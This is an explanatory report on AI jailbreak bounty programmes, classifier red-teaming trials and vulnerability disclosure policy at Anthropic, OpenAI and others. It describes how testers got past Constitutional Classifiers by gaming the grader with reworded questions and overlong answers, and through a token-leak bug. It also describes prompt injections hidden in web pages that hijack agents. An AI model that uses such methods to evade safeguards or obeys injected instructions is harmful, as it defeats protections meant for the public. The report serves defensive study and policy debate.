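The company does not publish its current grading rubric, but *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the one used in an earlier round. A model without safeguards answered each forbidden question, and another model turned the key information in those answers into a checklist. A grading model then counted how many of the checklist items appeared in the answer a bounty hunter had obtained. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unprotected model's average.

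With fixed questions and a fixed pass mark, Anthropic and the hunters have less to argue about, and Anthropic can compare one round with the next. But hunters search only for what the questions cover. The programme pays only for biology jailbreaks, not for one that makes the model write ransomware, though Anthropic takes reports of cyber jailbreaks through a separate channel for Fable 5.

Anthropic's bug bounty used to have a wider scope and a lower maximum reward. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, from August 2024, offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks concerning cybersecurity or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) raised the maximum to $25,000 and limited the scope to CBRN weapons. Both rounds tested unreleased classifiers, so Anthropic could fix the vulnerabilities found before release. The present programme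 mainly tests the live system, where a reported vulnerability stays open to everyone until Anthropic fixes it.

### OpenAI's biology bounty and its Safety Bug Bounty

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) promised $25,000 to the first person who wrote a single prompt that made GPT-5 answer ten biology and chemistry questions. The prompt had to work in a new chat without triggering the company's moderation. A team that needed several prompts could win $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize for the first finder but cut the list to five biology questions. It covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, a version of OpenAI's coding assistant, and dropped the set prize for several prompts, though OpenAI could still make smaller awards for partial success.

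In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned this into a standing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from the scope on 27 July and kept GPT-5.6. Applicants still need OpenAI's approval and must sign a nondisclosure agreement.

The single-prompt rule favours jailbreaks that anyone could copy and paste. These are dangerous because they take no skill to use, and they would score high for ease of deployment on the Frontier Model Forum's scale. However, a patient attacker can send hundreds of messages and change tactics for each question, and a researcher who demonstrated such an attack could get at most a partial award. Anthropic's rules require a general technique, but it doesn't have to fit into one prompt. Anthropic also promises to pay for every new universal jailbreak, whereas only the first person to find one in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 round could claim the main prize.

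In March, OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Bug Bounty that is open to the public and covers different failures, most of which concern agents. The company pays, for example, for prompt injections that reliably make a victim's agent leak private information or do something harmful. It also accepts reports of agents performing forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, leaks of its proprietary information, and ways to evade account bans. The maximum reward is $7,500, according to Quinn. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* adds that a report must describe material harm and a problem that clear steps can fix, and that researchers may attack only their own test accounts.

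OpenAI's public bug bounty does not cover jailbreaks, and OpenAI refers people who find them to its private campaigns. The public bounty specifically excludes getting a model to be rude or to repeat what a search engine would turn up. This is consistent with the position OpenAI took on jailbreaks in 2023.

A prompt injection must also work at least half the time. The Effective Altruism Forum post *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that this is far too strict because a vulnerability that rarely works can still do great damage. That is right for prompt injections, because attackers can aim them at many people at once. If 1,000 agents read a web page with a hidden instruction that works 5% of the time, the attacker takes over about 50 of them.

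The rule does reduce the work for OpenAI's staff. If an attack succeeds half the time, five attempts have a 97% chance of reproducing it. At a 5% success rate, staff would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance. But a program can make 59 attempts without supervision, so OpenAI could accept much less reliable attacks with little extra work if each report included a test it could run automatically.

### What other developers pay for

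Google's public programme pays for reports of AI systems taking harmful actions on an attacker's behalf, leaking private data or giving away a model's parameters. It excludes jailbreaks, according to a forum post. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared seven developers and found that Meta paid only for privacy and security flaws and that xAI had no bounty for universal jailbreaks. The comparison did not cover Microsoft, and Meta and xAI may have changed their rules since.

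| Developer | What earns money | Top reward | Jailbreaks | Rules as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Universal jailbreaks on biology | $35,000 | Yes, by application | March 2026 |
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biology | $50,000 | Yes, by application | July 2026 |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of company secrets, evasion of bans | $7,500 | No | March 2026 |
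| Google | Rogue actions, data leaks, model theft and similar flaws | $20,000 | No | 2026 |
| Meta | Privacy and security flaws, such as extraction of training data | Not stated in the comparison | No | July 2025 |
| xAI | Nothing for universal jailbreaks | None | No | July 2025 |

Google and xAI would face large payouts if they copied Anthropic's offer. At $35,000 each, the 448 universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found for Grok 4.5 would cost xAI $15.7 million, and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost only about $278 to find. Paying only for new techniques would reduce the bill, but xAI would still spend a great deal to learn that its safeguards are weak. A developer does better to spend the money on its safeguards first and offer a jailbreak bounty once finds have become rare.

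FAR.AI spent more than $14,200 searching for a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol without finding one. The rewards of $35,000 and $50,000 are larger, but nobody knows how much more a successful search would have cost.

### The trials of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published fuller results than its competitors. Outsiders first tested its classifiers for CBRN weapons, called Constitutional Classifiers, in a round announced in August 2024. Of 800 applicants, the company invited 405, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Over two months, participants tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions using a single technique. They knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could revise a report once after learning which answers had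 passed.

None of their 113 reports got passing answers to all ten questions, and only nine got more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unprotected model would give, no report got passing answers to more than five, and the best participant got six across all his reports combined. Sharma and colleagues put the total effort at about 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), based on usage logs and participants' own estimates. Anthropic paid $95,000, or roughly $20 an hour.

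Several facts weaken this result. The prototype would have refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, and a safeguard that refuses that much will also stop many attacks. Participants earned their money as soon as an answer had half the detail of an unprotected model's answer, so they had little reason to look for stronger attacks. Many of the best reports succeeded by exploiting the grader. Some participants reworded the questions until they sounded harmless, and others obtained very long answers that scored points for their length.

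One report did appear to contain a universal jailbreak. A mistake in the software around the classifier had let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count the report because the classifier itself had worked. The mistake would still have helped an attacker, so the claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak holds for the classifier but not quite for the system that participants were attacking.

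Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak counted as success, since one that worked on some of the questions would also show worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model of a many-step weapons project to answer this kind of objection. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, his chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The researchers acknowledge that the model treats the steps as independent and equally hard. In practice an attacker could look up a missing step in a textbook or try a different jailbreak on it, so Willison's objection has some force. A developer that wants to know how far an attacker could get should count partial jailbreaks and consider what a person could do by combining several.

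Anthropic then opened a test to everyone. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post on the company's website, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 3 to 10 February 2025. The test had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons, and participants had to pass them one at a time. On the third day Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

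Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two people, had a universal jailbreak. Another participant's technique was borderline because it required some changes between questions and he had to supply parts of one answer himself. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, including extra prizes for the two who had won nothing under the original rules.

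Anthropic points out that the demonstration made things easier for attackers in two ways. Attackers learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone making a real weapon would have to test the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in real use it could have updated them after seeing the first attacks. The grader wrongly refused to grade about 1% of submissions, but Anthropic found that correct grading would have changed only 0.26% of outcomes.

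Later rounds measured effort by the number of queries. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack got more than five of eight CBRN questions answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. They compared an older design, which checked requests and answers separately, with one that checks each answer together with its request. They also tested a two-stage version that needs less computation and is arranged much like OpenAI's two tiers.

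| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Universal jailbreaks from bounty participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Request and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | None at full detail |

The improvement may be smaller than these rates suggest. At the older design's rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four high-risk vulnerabilities, and two or fewer would turn up by chance about one time in five. The last column also mixes two standards. The four jailbreaks of the older design and the one of its successor drew answers to every question with half the detail an unprotected model gives. For the two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues report only that no jailbreak drew answers as detailed as an unprotected model's on all eight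 questions. The questions and payments had also changed by the time that system was tested.

The final system in the series combined the two-stage design with a check on the main model's internal computations. Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on it, and none got fully detailed answers to all eight questions. It flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, whereas the 2024 prototype had resisted attacks by refusing a large share of all requests.

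### What an empty search shows

The 2024 participants found no universal jailbreak of the classifier in more than 3,000 hours, and this allows an estimate of how rare such jailbreaks were. Suppose that people find them at random moments, at a constant rate of *r* per hour. The chance of finding none in *N* hours is then e^(−*rN*). It falls to 5% when *rN* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is very nearly 3. With 95% confidence, then, the rate is no higher than

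*r* = 3/*N*

After 3,000 hours without a find, the true rate could still be as high as one per 1,000 hours. With the central estimate of 4,720 hours, it could be as high as one per 1,600.

The 2024 trial's result sounded very good, but it cannot rule out a rate of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, which would produce many jailbreaks once many people were searching. The 339 people in the public demonstration put in 3,700 hours in a week, so at that rate a group of their size would expect to find three or four every week. The final system of 2026 withstood 1,700 hours of attacks, which allows a rate of up to one per 570 hours. That bound is looser than the 2024 prototype's because people spent less time attacking the newer system, which is probably better.

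To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one per 100,000 hours, a developer would need 300,000 hours of testing without a find, or about 150 people working full time for a year. At $20 an hour, as in the 2024 trial, this would cost $6 million. A large company could afford that, but it would struggle to find enough good testers, and strictly speaking, the count would restart whenever it replaced the model or the classifiers.

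The calculation assumes that the success rate stays constant, but the public demonstration suggests that it doesn't. With a constant rate over seven equally busy days, the chance that all four successes would fall on the last two days is less than 1%. Participants had to work their way up through the levels and learned as they went, and the prizes may also have attracted stronger participants on the third day. Whatever the reason, the success rate early in a search is a poor guide to the rate later on.

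It also assumes that everyone's hours are equally productive. If jailbreaking depends on rare talent, the number of people matters more than the number of hours. Applying the same rule to people gives 3/183, so up to 1.6% of similar participants might have been able to find a universal jailbreak even though none of the 183 did. In the demonstration, one team among 339 participants succeeded.

Most importantly, the estimate applies to real attackers only if they search as bounty hunters do. Attackers get no grader or free account, and the developer may ban them or change the classifiers while they work. But they can exchange techniques, which bounty participants under a nondisclosure agreement are not allowed to do, and a state or a rich criminal group can keep experts on the problem for months. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty found universal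 jailbreaks of the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools, whereas the bounty participants had found none that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. A bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak is therefore decent evidence that amateurs with a few dozen hours will probably fail, but weak evidence about attackers with more skill and patience.

### Report, sell, publish or keep

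Someone who finds a jailbreak can report it, sell it, publish it or keep it private. A bounty makes reporting pay better, but how much better depends on how hard jailbreaks are to find. If each one took 1,000 hours, Anthropic's $35,000 would come to $35 an hour and OpenAI's $50,000 to $50 an hour, with less for findings the company judged to be old or not quite universal. Skilled security researchers can probably earn more from ordinary consulting. The four universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's older design took an average of only 27 hours, which would mean a much higher hourly rate, but that average leaves out everyone who tried and failed.

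As safeguards improve and people find vulnerabilities less often, developers have to offer larger bounties to keep the hourly reward the same. This may be why Anthropic and OpenAI have raised theirs. Developers also need people who can do the work. The best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. But Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the most advanced models, because attacking agents requires much more technical preparation than tricking a chatbot.

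People who find jailbreaks can build a reputation by publishing them. Participants in Anthropic's programme may say that they took part, but they need permission to describe any jailbreak, even after the company has fixed it. People who enjoy showing off their work therefore have a reason to stay out of the programme and post what they find. Anthropic does accept reports of universal jailbreaks that people come across on public forums, but according to the forum post on AI bounties, the company did not explicitly promise to pay for them.

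A jailbreak of a hosted model can be hard to sell because it loses its value once the developer blocks it, which could happen soon after the sale. The same risk gives people who use jailbreaks themselves a reason to keep them secret, as the Discord group in the 2023 study apparently did.

Someone who wants to build a weapon will not report the most useful vulnerability he has found, whatever the bounty. Bounties help against such people only if a researcher independently finds the same vulnerability and the developer fixes it. This will happen often if a model has few vulnerabilities and rarely if it has very many. Nobody has measured which is the case for any current model.

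Bounties for conventional security flaws are higher. OpenAI raised its maximum from $20,000 to $100,000 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that since November 2026 a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT has earned up to $30,000, and an exceptional one can earn $172,000 with bonuses. The $172,000 payout is more than three times the bounty for a universal biology jailbreak. OpenAI's self-interest may explain part of the gap, because a stolen customer database hurts the company directly, while the harm from a biological weapon would fall mostly on other people. Security researchers can also sell their skills to many other companies, which pushes prices up.

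OpenAI also promised to pay the difference on security reports that it had rewarded in the 30 days before the increase. This is sensible because researchers who expect rewards to rise have a reason to delay reporting a finding, and the rule partly removes that reason. OpenAI did not mention such a payment in its announcement about the biology bounty when the reward doubled in July.

The developer both judges the reports and pays for them, and outsiders cannot tell whether it judges fairly. The forum post reports that OpenAI had rewarded only six reports under the Safety Bug Bounty, and that the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The post suggests that the systems may be robust, that few people may know about the programme, or that OpenAI may be rejecting reports to save money. Its writer thinks robustness is the most likely reason. The post proposes that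 OpenAI publish how many reports it received and why it rejected them, which could settle much of this.

The post also suggests that language models could grade submissions, so that developers could admit more people. But participants in the 2024 trial learned to score well with an automatic grader without getting much useful information out of the model, and an open programme would attract many more people with time to practise this.

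### The cost of reading reports

Someone has to check every report, and AI has made false reports very easy to write. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after six years. In Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports*, curl's founder Daniel Stenberg says that more than 15% of reports used to describe real vulnerabilities, but that the share fell below 5% in 2025 while the number of reports doubled. If 2024 was a typical year, his team found at least about a third fewer real flaws in 2025.

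HackerOne stopped taking new submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty in March. The company behind the database program Turso closed its bounty in May, and IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?* quotes its complaint that a bogus report takes perhaps a minute to generate and hours to read and answer. On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source software. It blamed automated submissions, most of them invalid, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* reports that Intel suspended a bounty worth up to $100,000 per flaw, although Intel has not confirmed that AI-written reports were the reason.

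AI companies also run conventional software bounties like these. Anthropic's security bounty, which excludes jailbreaks, requires a working demonstration of every flaw, and the company may close false AI-written reports without discussion. Google made a similar change to its Android and Chrome programmes in April, asking for short reports that contain little more than a way to reproduce the flaw. One security manager told IT Brew that this works because a bogus report cannot contain a good reproduction.

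Jailbreak bounties should suffer less from the flood of false reports. The developer can run the reported prompt against its fixed questions and have a program grade the answers, so checking a false report takes little computing and almost no staff time. Most jailbreak programmes also admit only approved applicants. Reports about agents or leaked data have neither protection, because no list of questions can establish whether a user's private data has leaked.

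A case on Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts OpenAI's security bounty, shows how such a report can be dismissed at first. Uzonyi (2026), in *URGENT*, writes that during ordinary use, ChatGPT gave him what looked like another person's medical information. When he reported it, a reviewer closed the report as "Not reproducible" and asked for proof of impact, and staff marked a follow-up as a duplicate. After he filed another report, OpenAI reopened the case, saying that a broader internal review had validated the underlying technical issue and that it occurred only in narrow conditions. The company fixed the problem, gave it the highest priority and paid him $2,000.

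Uzonyi believes the reviewers first mistook a real leak for a hallucination. His own record shows that staff rejected a report that OpenAI later accepted, but the reason they gave was that they could not reproduce it, and he is inferring what they thought. He also writes in his summary that OpenAI confirmed the data belonged to another user, but later writes that OpenAI confirmed neither this nor that the text contained any personal or health information. The public record shows that the flaw was real and the first rejection was a mistake, but not whether he saw a real patient's file.

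Rerunning the prompt was a poor test in any case. A second attempt would probably have produced a different medical record if ChatGPT had invented the first, or nothing if a rare fault had leaked another user's file, so the reviewer would have failed to reproduce the report either way. Uzonyi recommends comparing the reported text with the company's own records before closing such a case, and treating specific, consistent personal details as a reason to do so. Language models invent such details easily, so many of these checks would turn up nothing, and a person or program at OpenAI would have to search users' private files. But only OpenAI can make the comparison, and a reporter outside the company has no other way to prove that a leak is real.

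## Who may test, report and publish

Someone who finds a flaw in a product can tell only its maker, tell the public immediately, or tell the maker first and the public later, which security researchers call coordinated disclosure. The choice affects how many attackers learn of the flaw while they can still exploit it, and whether anyone outside the company can check the fix.

### How software security arrived at a deadline

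The *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* from NCSC, the British cyber security centre, recommends that organisations set up a dedicated email address or web form so that private reports reach people who can fix the problem. Private reporting keeps the details from attackers, but the company can take as long as it likes to respond. In the 1990s many finders got no useful reply, and some began posting full details on public mailing lists. This gave companies a strong reason to act quickly, but attackers could read the lists too.

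The software industry settled on a time limit for keeping reported flaws private. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has taken reports of software flaws since 1988. It tells the affected companies, helps arrange fixes and publishes an advisory, normally 45 days after the first report even if no fix exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, popularised a limit of 90 days. A deadline gives companies time to fix a flaw and a reason not to delay, because the details will be published even if they don't fix it.

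AI developers accept such limits when they find the flaws themselves. Anthropic (2026) uses Claude to search open-source software for flaws, tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to issue a fix. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, the company aims to share details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, or after a patch comes out, unless there is a compelling security reason not to. Anthropic's safety bounty for jailbreaks of its own models sets no date after which participants may publish.

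### One jailbreak, several companies

Software makers usually need time to write a patch, and their customers then need time to install it. The developer of a hosted model can change its classifiers for everyone at once, so on this count a jailbreak should need a shorter delay before publication than a software flaw.

Publishing a fixed flaw can be riskier for AI systems than for ordinary software. Once customers have installed a software patch, publishing the flaw does them little harm. But a patch for a jailbreak may stop only the reported wording, and the 2023 study of shared prompts found that changing a few words restored much of an attack's strength. Publishing a "fixed" jailbreak may therefore give attackers a starting point for the next one. The developer can try variants before it agrees to publication, but it will never find them all.

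A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, as the gibberish strings of 2023 did. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, describes universal jailbreaks as coordination problems rather than one company's bugs. If a technique works on five models and the finder tells one developer, the other four models stay vulnerable unless somebody passes the report on. CERT/CC has long passed on reports of flaws in code that many products share. The *FLARE-AI* project studied 12 existing reporting systems and found that organisations receiving reports about AI models rarely share them with each other.

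Many AI companies would not have accepted the report. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) covers 264 companies, of which 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 48 mentioned AI in their policies. Of the policies that took a position on each flaw, 9 of 10 accepted reports of model theft and 10 of 14 accepted prompt injections, but only 3 of 11 accepted jailbreaks. The numbers are small, and the policies date from August 2025 or earlier, but the pattern makes commercial sense because model theft hurts the company and prompt injection hurts its customers.

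Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent fully. The first reason is a normal test in software security, where the person at risk is usually the user whose data leaks. It doesn't work for a jailbreak that helps someone make a biological weapon, because the user is the attacker and the victims are other people. The second reason would also justify refusing ordinary bug reports, since software bugs can't be fully prevented either.

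Outsiders who report jailbreaks anyway can get very little response. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS and co-author of the AI Frontiers article, emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply and cannot know whether xAI acted on the email. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, where a user can mark an answer as unsafe but cannot describe the method that produced it.

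Barton-Cooper and his co-author Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, suspect that fear of lawsuits plays a part. If a developer records a danger and doesn't fix it, people harmed by the model could use the record to prove negligence. The motive is plausible, but ignoring a report is a poor defence because the sender keeps a dated copy.

Anthropic accepts jailbreak reports outside its bounty. In the May 2026 policy for its separate security bounty, it invites anyone who finds a jailbreak to email enough detail to replicate it. The company promises to acknowledge reports of software flaws within three business days, but it is unclear whether that promise covers emailed jailbreaks.

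### Two sets of terms at Anthropic

The secrecy agreement for Anthropic's biology bounty covers open and repaired jailbreaks, the test questions, details of the classifiers, information about the models and the names of other participants. Anthropic may store, share and publish participants' submissions indefinitely. The company alone therefore chooses which results the public sees.

In July 2026 Anthropic opened an unpaid channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, on quite different terms. According to AI Frontiers, anyone may submit a report without signing a secrecy agreement. Finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) already gave finders of ordinary software flaws a similar freedom to report them elsewhere.

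| Channel | Who may report | When the finder may publish | May the finder tell other developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Only with consent, even after a repair | No exception in the terms |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber jailbreaks | Anyone | Once both sides have agreed the timing | Yes |
| Anthropic, software flaws | Anyone | After written confirmation from Anthropic | Yes, for similar flaws in their services |
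| OpenAI, biology bounty | Accepted applicants | The secrecy agreement covers all findings | Unclear, according to AI Frontiers |

Even the more open terms depend on the company's cooperation. A researcher who finds a software flaw must wait for Anthropic's written confirmation, and the policy sets no deadline for it, though it refers to HackerOne's general disclosure guidelines. If the researcher and Anthropic cannot agree on timing, the researcher has much less leverage than under a fixed 45-day limit.

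Gleave and Barton-Cooper attribute the difference between the programmes to outside pressure. The government had just forced Fable 5 off the market over a cyber jailbreak, so Anthropic needed to show that it handled such reports well, while nothing similar had happened with biology. The timing fits, but the subject also matters. Many cyber jailbreaks expose work that defenders do every day, and defenders can use what they learn to repair their software. A detailed answer about growing a virus has few such uses, and people can't be protected from a virus as quickly as a server can be patched. That explains why prompts and answers in biology are kept secret, but not why a participant may never mention that he found a jailbreak two years ago and that the company has since fixed it.

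Anthropic has relaxed its confidentiality rules elsewhere after criticism. The trusted partners in Project Glasswing found flaws in software that many outsiders also used. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports that a change in the confidentiality terms let JPMorganChase tell smaller banks about such flaws. The congressman Josh Gottheimer argued that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others. His principle applies at least as well to a jailbreak that works on a competitor's model, because the people who need the warning may not know they are exposed.

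### What secrecy protects and what it costs

The best argument for secrecy is that once a jailbreak prompt is published, anyone who can paste text into a chatbot can use it, even if it took an expert a month to develop. This argument is very strong for jailbreaks that help with weapons of mass destruction, as long as they still work, and few critics of the bounties dispute it. Gleave and Barton-Cooper themselves say that posting a powerful jailbreak on social media is unsafe.

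But keeping a vulnerability secret protects people only until an attacker finds it too. If, for illustration, the chance of an attacker finding it independently were 1% each day, the chance that one had found it would be 26% after 30 days, 60% after 90 days and 97% after a year. Nobody knows the real daily figure, which must vary enormously between jailbreaks. At any constant rate, though, the danger grows with each week the vulnerability goes unrepaired, and people outside the company don't know about it while the company stays silent.

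Strict secrecy can also cause leaks, since many people who refuse to sign a secrecy agreement post their findings on X instead. Users of the forum Hacker News complained that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty left rejected participants without recourse and still bound to secrecy. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. Developers may well lose some of their best reports this way, but they cannot measure the loss because they don't know how many people chose not to apply.

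Supporters of openness argue first that publishing flaws pushes companies to fix them. Disclosure deadlines work in software because customers can leave and other companies can demand a fix. The same pressure should work on AI developers. But the public cannot easily tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. A developer might rush out a clumsy classifier to end bad headlines about a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new, and block many honest requests as a result. A shared severity rating would help if people trusted whoever assigned it.

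Openness also allows independent checking, which the public could not do during the Fable 5 dispute. For more than two weeks, they had to rely on people who knew what was in Amazon's report, such as Moussouris and the unnamed sources in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Anthropic did not publish its comparison with weaker models until 30 June, and outsiders could not repeat it because they did not have the prompts.

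A few outside experts with the report and access to several companies' models could have made the comparison within days. This would not have required publishing the prompts in June, which the officials who feared the worst could fairly call reckless. The need for secrecy is a poor reason to let only the developer read a report, since outside readers can be chosen carefully.

The last argument for openness is that other people need a warning. Other developers do if a jailbreak also works on their models. The case is weaker for ordinary users than it is in software, where a warning tells people to install an update. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes can do nothing about a biology jailbreak. But companies that build products on a model can respond to a warning about a prompt injection, for example by removing an agent's access to email until the developer fixes the flaw.

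Gleave and Barton-Cooper would let developers keep harmful answers and full prompts secret but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could also report to governments and other affected developers at any time. These rules would protect against copied jailbreaks nearly as well as full secrecy does, and outsiders would learn how often jailbreaks turn up and how long repairs take. Gleave and Barton-Cooper are not neutral, since Barton-Cooper has had a report ignored and FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, might gain work from a stricter system. But they are asking for less disclosure than software companies already accept.

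### Legal risks for testers

A tester has to ask a model for things its developer forbids, and so may break the terms of service before finding anything to report. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. A ban can harm someone who needs the same model for other work. Automated monitoring makes the problem worse because a researcher testing a safeguard looks much like a criminal doing the same.

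Computer-misuse law adds a second risk. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes unauthorised access to computers. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the act, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told CyberScoop that this policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. This is probably because it protects people looking for security flaws. Someone who checks whether a chatbot gives racist advice or helps with a poison is studying the model's behaviour, and a prosecutor could argue that no computer's security was at stake.

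Prosecution seems unlikely for someone who jailbreaks a chatbot through their own account. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that using permitted access for a forbidden purpose does not by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The legal risk is greater for people who test agents, because an agent can reach files and websites whose owners have not agreed to the testing. The Justice Department's policy against charging good-faith security researchers also binds only federal prosecutors, so a company could still sue.

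Safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers. HackerOne (2026) launched a standard version for AI research on 20 January. A company that adopts it also agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, to exempt the research from some of its terms of service, and to support the researcher if a third party makes a claim. The exemption matters most for jailbreaking, which usually breaks no rules other than the terms of service.

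HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, which gives general advice, argues that protection should apply by default, that no organisation should decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and that organisations should not withdraw protection afterwards. Anthropic's promise for software flaws falls short of this standard. Anthropic will take no legal action if "in our sole determination" the researcher made a good-faith effort to follow its policy, which includes the rule on publication. The promise does not mention account bans. A researcher who publishes early after months of silence therefore depends on the judgement of the company he has embarrassed.

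Adoption is uneven. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for conventional security research by default in new programmes, but each customer has to opt in to the AI version. At the launch the company listed Anthropic among its customers but named no adopters. Piao and colleagues had found some form of safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, against 18% of the others. However, most policies that mention jailbreaks exclude them, and a safe harbour may not cover testing outside a programme's scope. HackerOne's covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. A safe harbour also binds only the company that offers it, so a researcher who wants to try one jailbreak safely on several companies' models needs a safe harbour from each.

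### Sending one report to everyone affected

Suppose a researcher finds a biology jailbreak that works on Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. To get paid, he must apply to Anthropic and OpenAI separately and sign a secrecy agreement with each. Neither agreement clearly lets him tell the other company about the jailbreak. He can report it to Google through a feedback button.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed standard forms for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes with a wide scope and legal protection for researchers, and a central body to pass each report to everyone it concerns. Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, trace the paper to a workshop led by Stanford, MIT and Princeton, in which HackerOne took part. Myers, in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, reported that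 the team was planning a prototype website and looking for partners to test a coordination centre.

The prototype appeared on 1 July 2026 as FLARE-AI, a free tool that lets anyone report a flaw in any general-purpose AI system. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers. The user answers a few questions, and the tool prepares a single report for all the organisations that should see it. For now, it delivers reports only to the few organisations that have agreed to receive them (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*).

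One place to send reports is CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the centre's experts will review the reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also issue CVE numbers, which could give some AI flaws the public record that jailbreaks don't get under OpenAI's own numbering policy. But CERT/CC depends on developers choosing to cooperate. It would also have to guard its collection of working jailbreaks at least as well as the developers guard theirs, because the collection would attract thieves.

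In Britain, the NCSC and the AI Security Institute have encouraged programmes of this kind without settling who may publish. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, their joint post of September 2025, *From bugs to bypasses*, advises defining the scope clearly, fixing known weaknesses before inviting outsiders, and making reports easy to track and reproduce. The two bodies also warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work and that a programme does not in itself make a model safer. They left open how public such programmes should be and how companies should handle attacks that carry over from one model to another.

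Companies have begun to share findings with each other. The Frontier Model Forum has an information-sharing agreement that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though AI Frontiers has asked the Forum to disclose how much its members use it. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, which SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as a confidential channel for security incidents, misbehaving agents and near misses. The alliance behind it, with more than 120 member organisations, would analyse the reports and notify the parties affected. Both arrangements can get a warning to a competitor quickly, but neither gives independent finders the right to publish.

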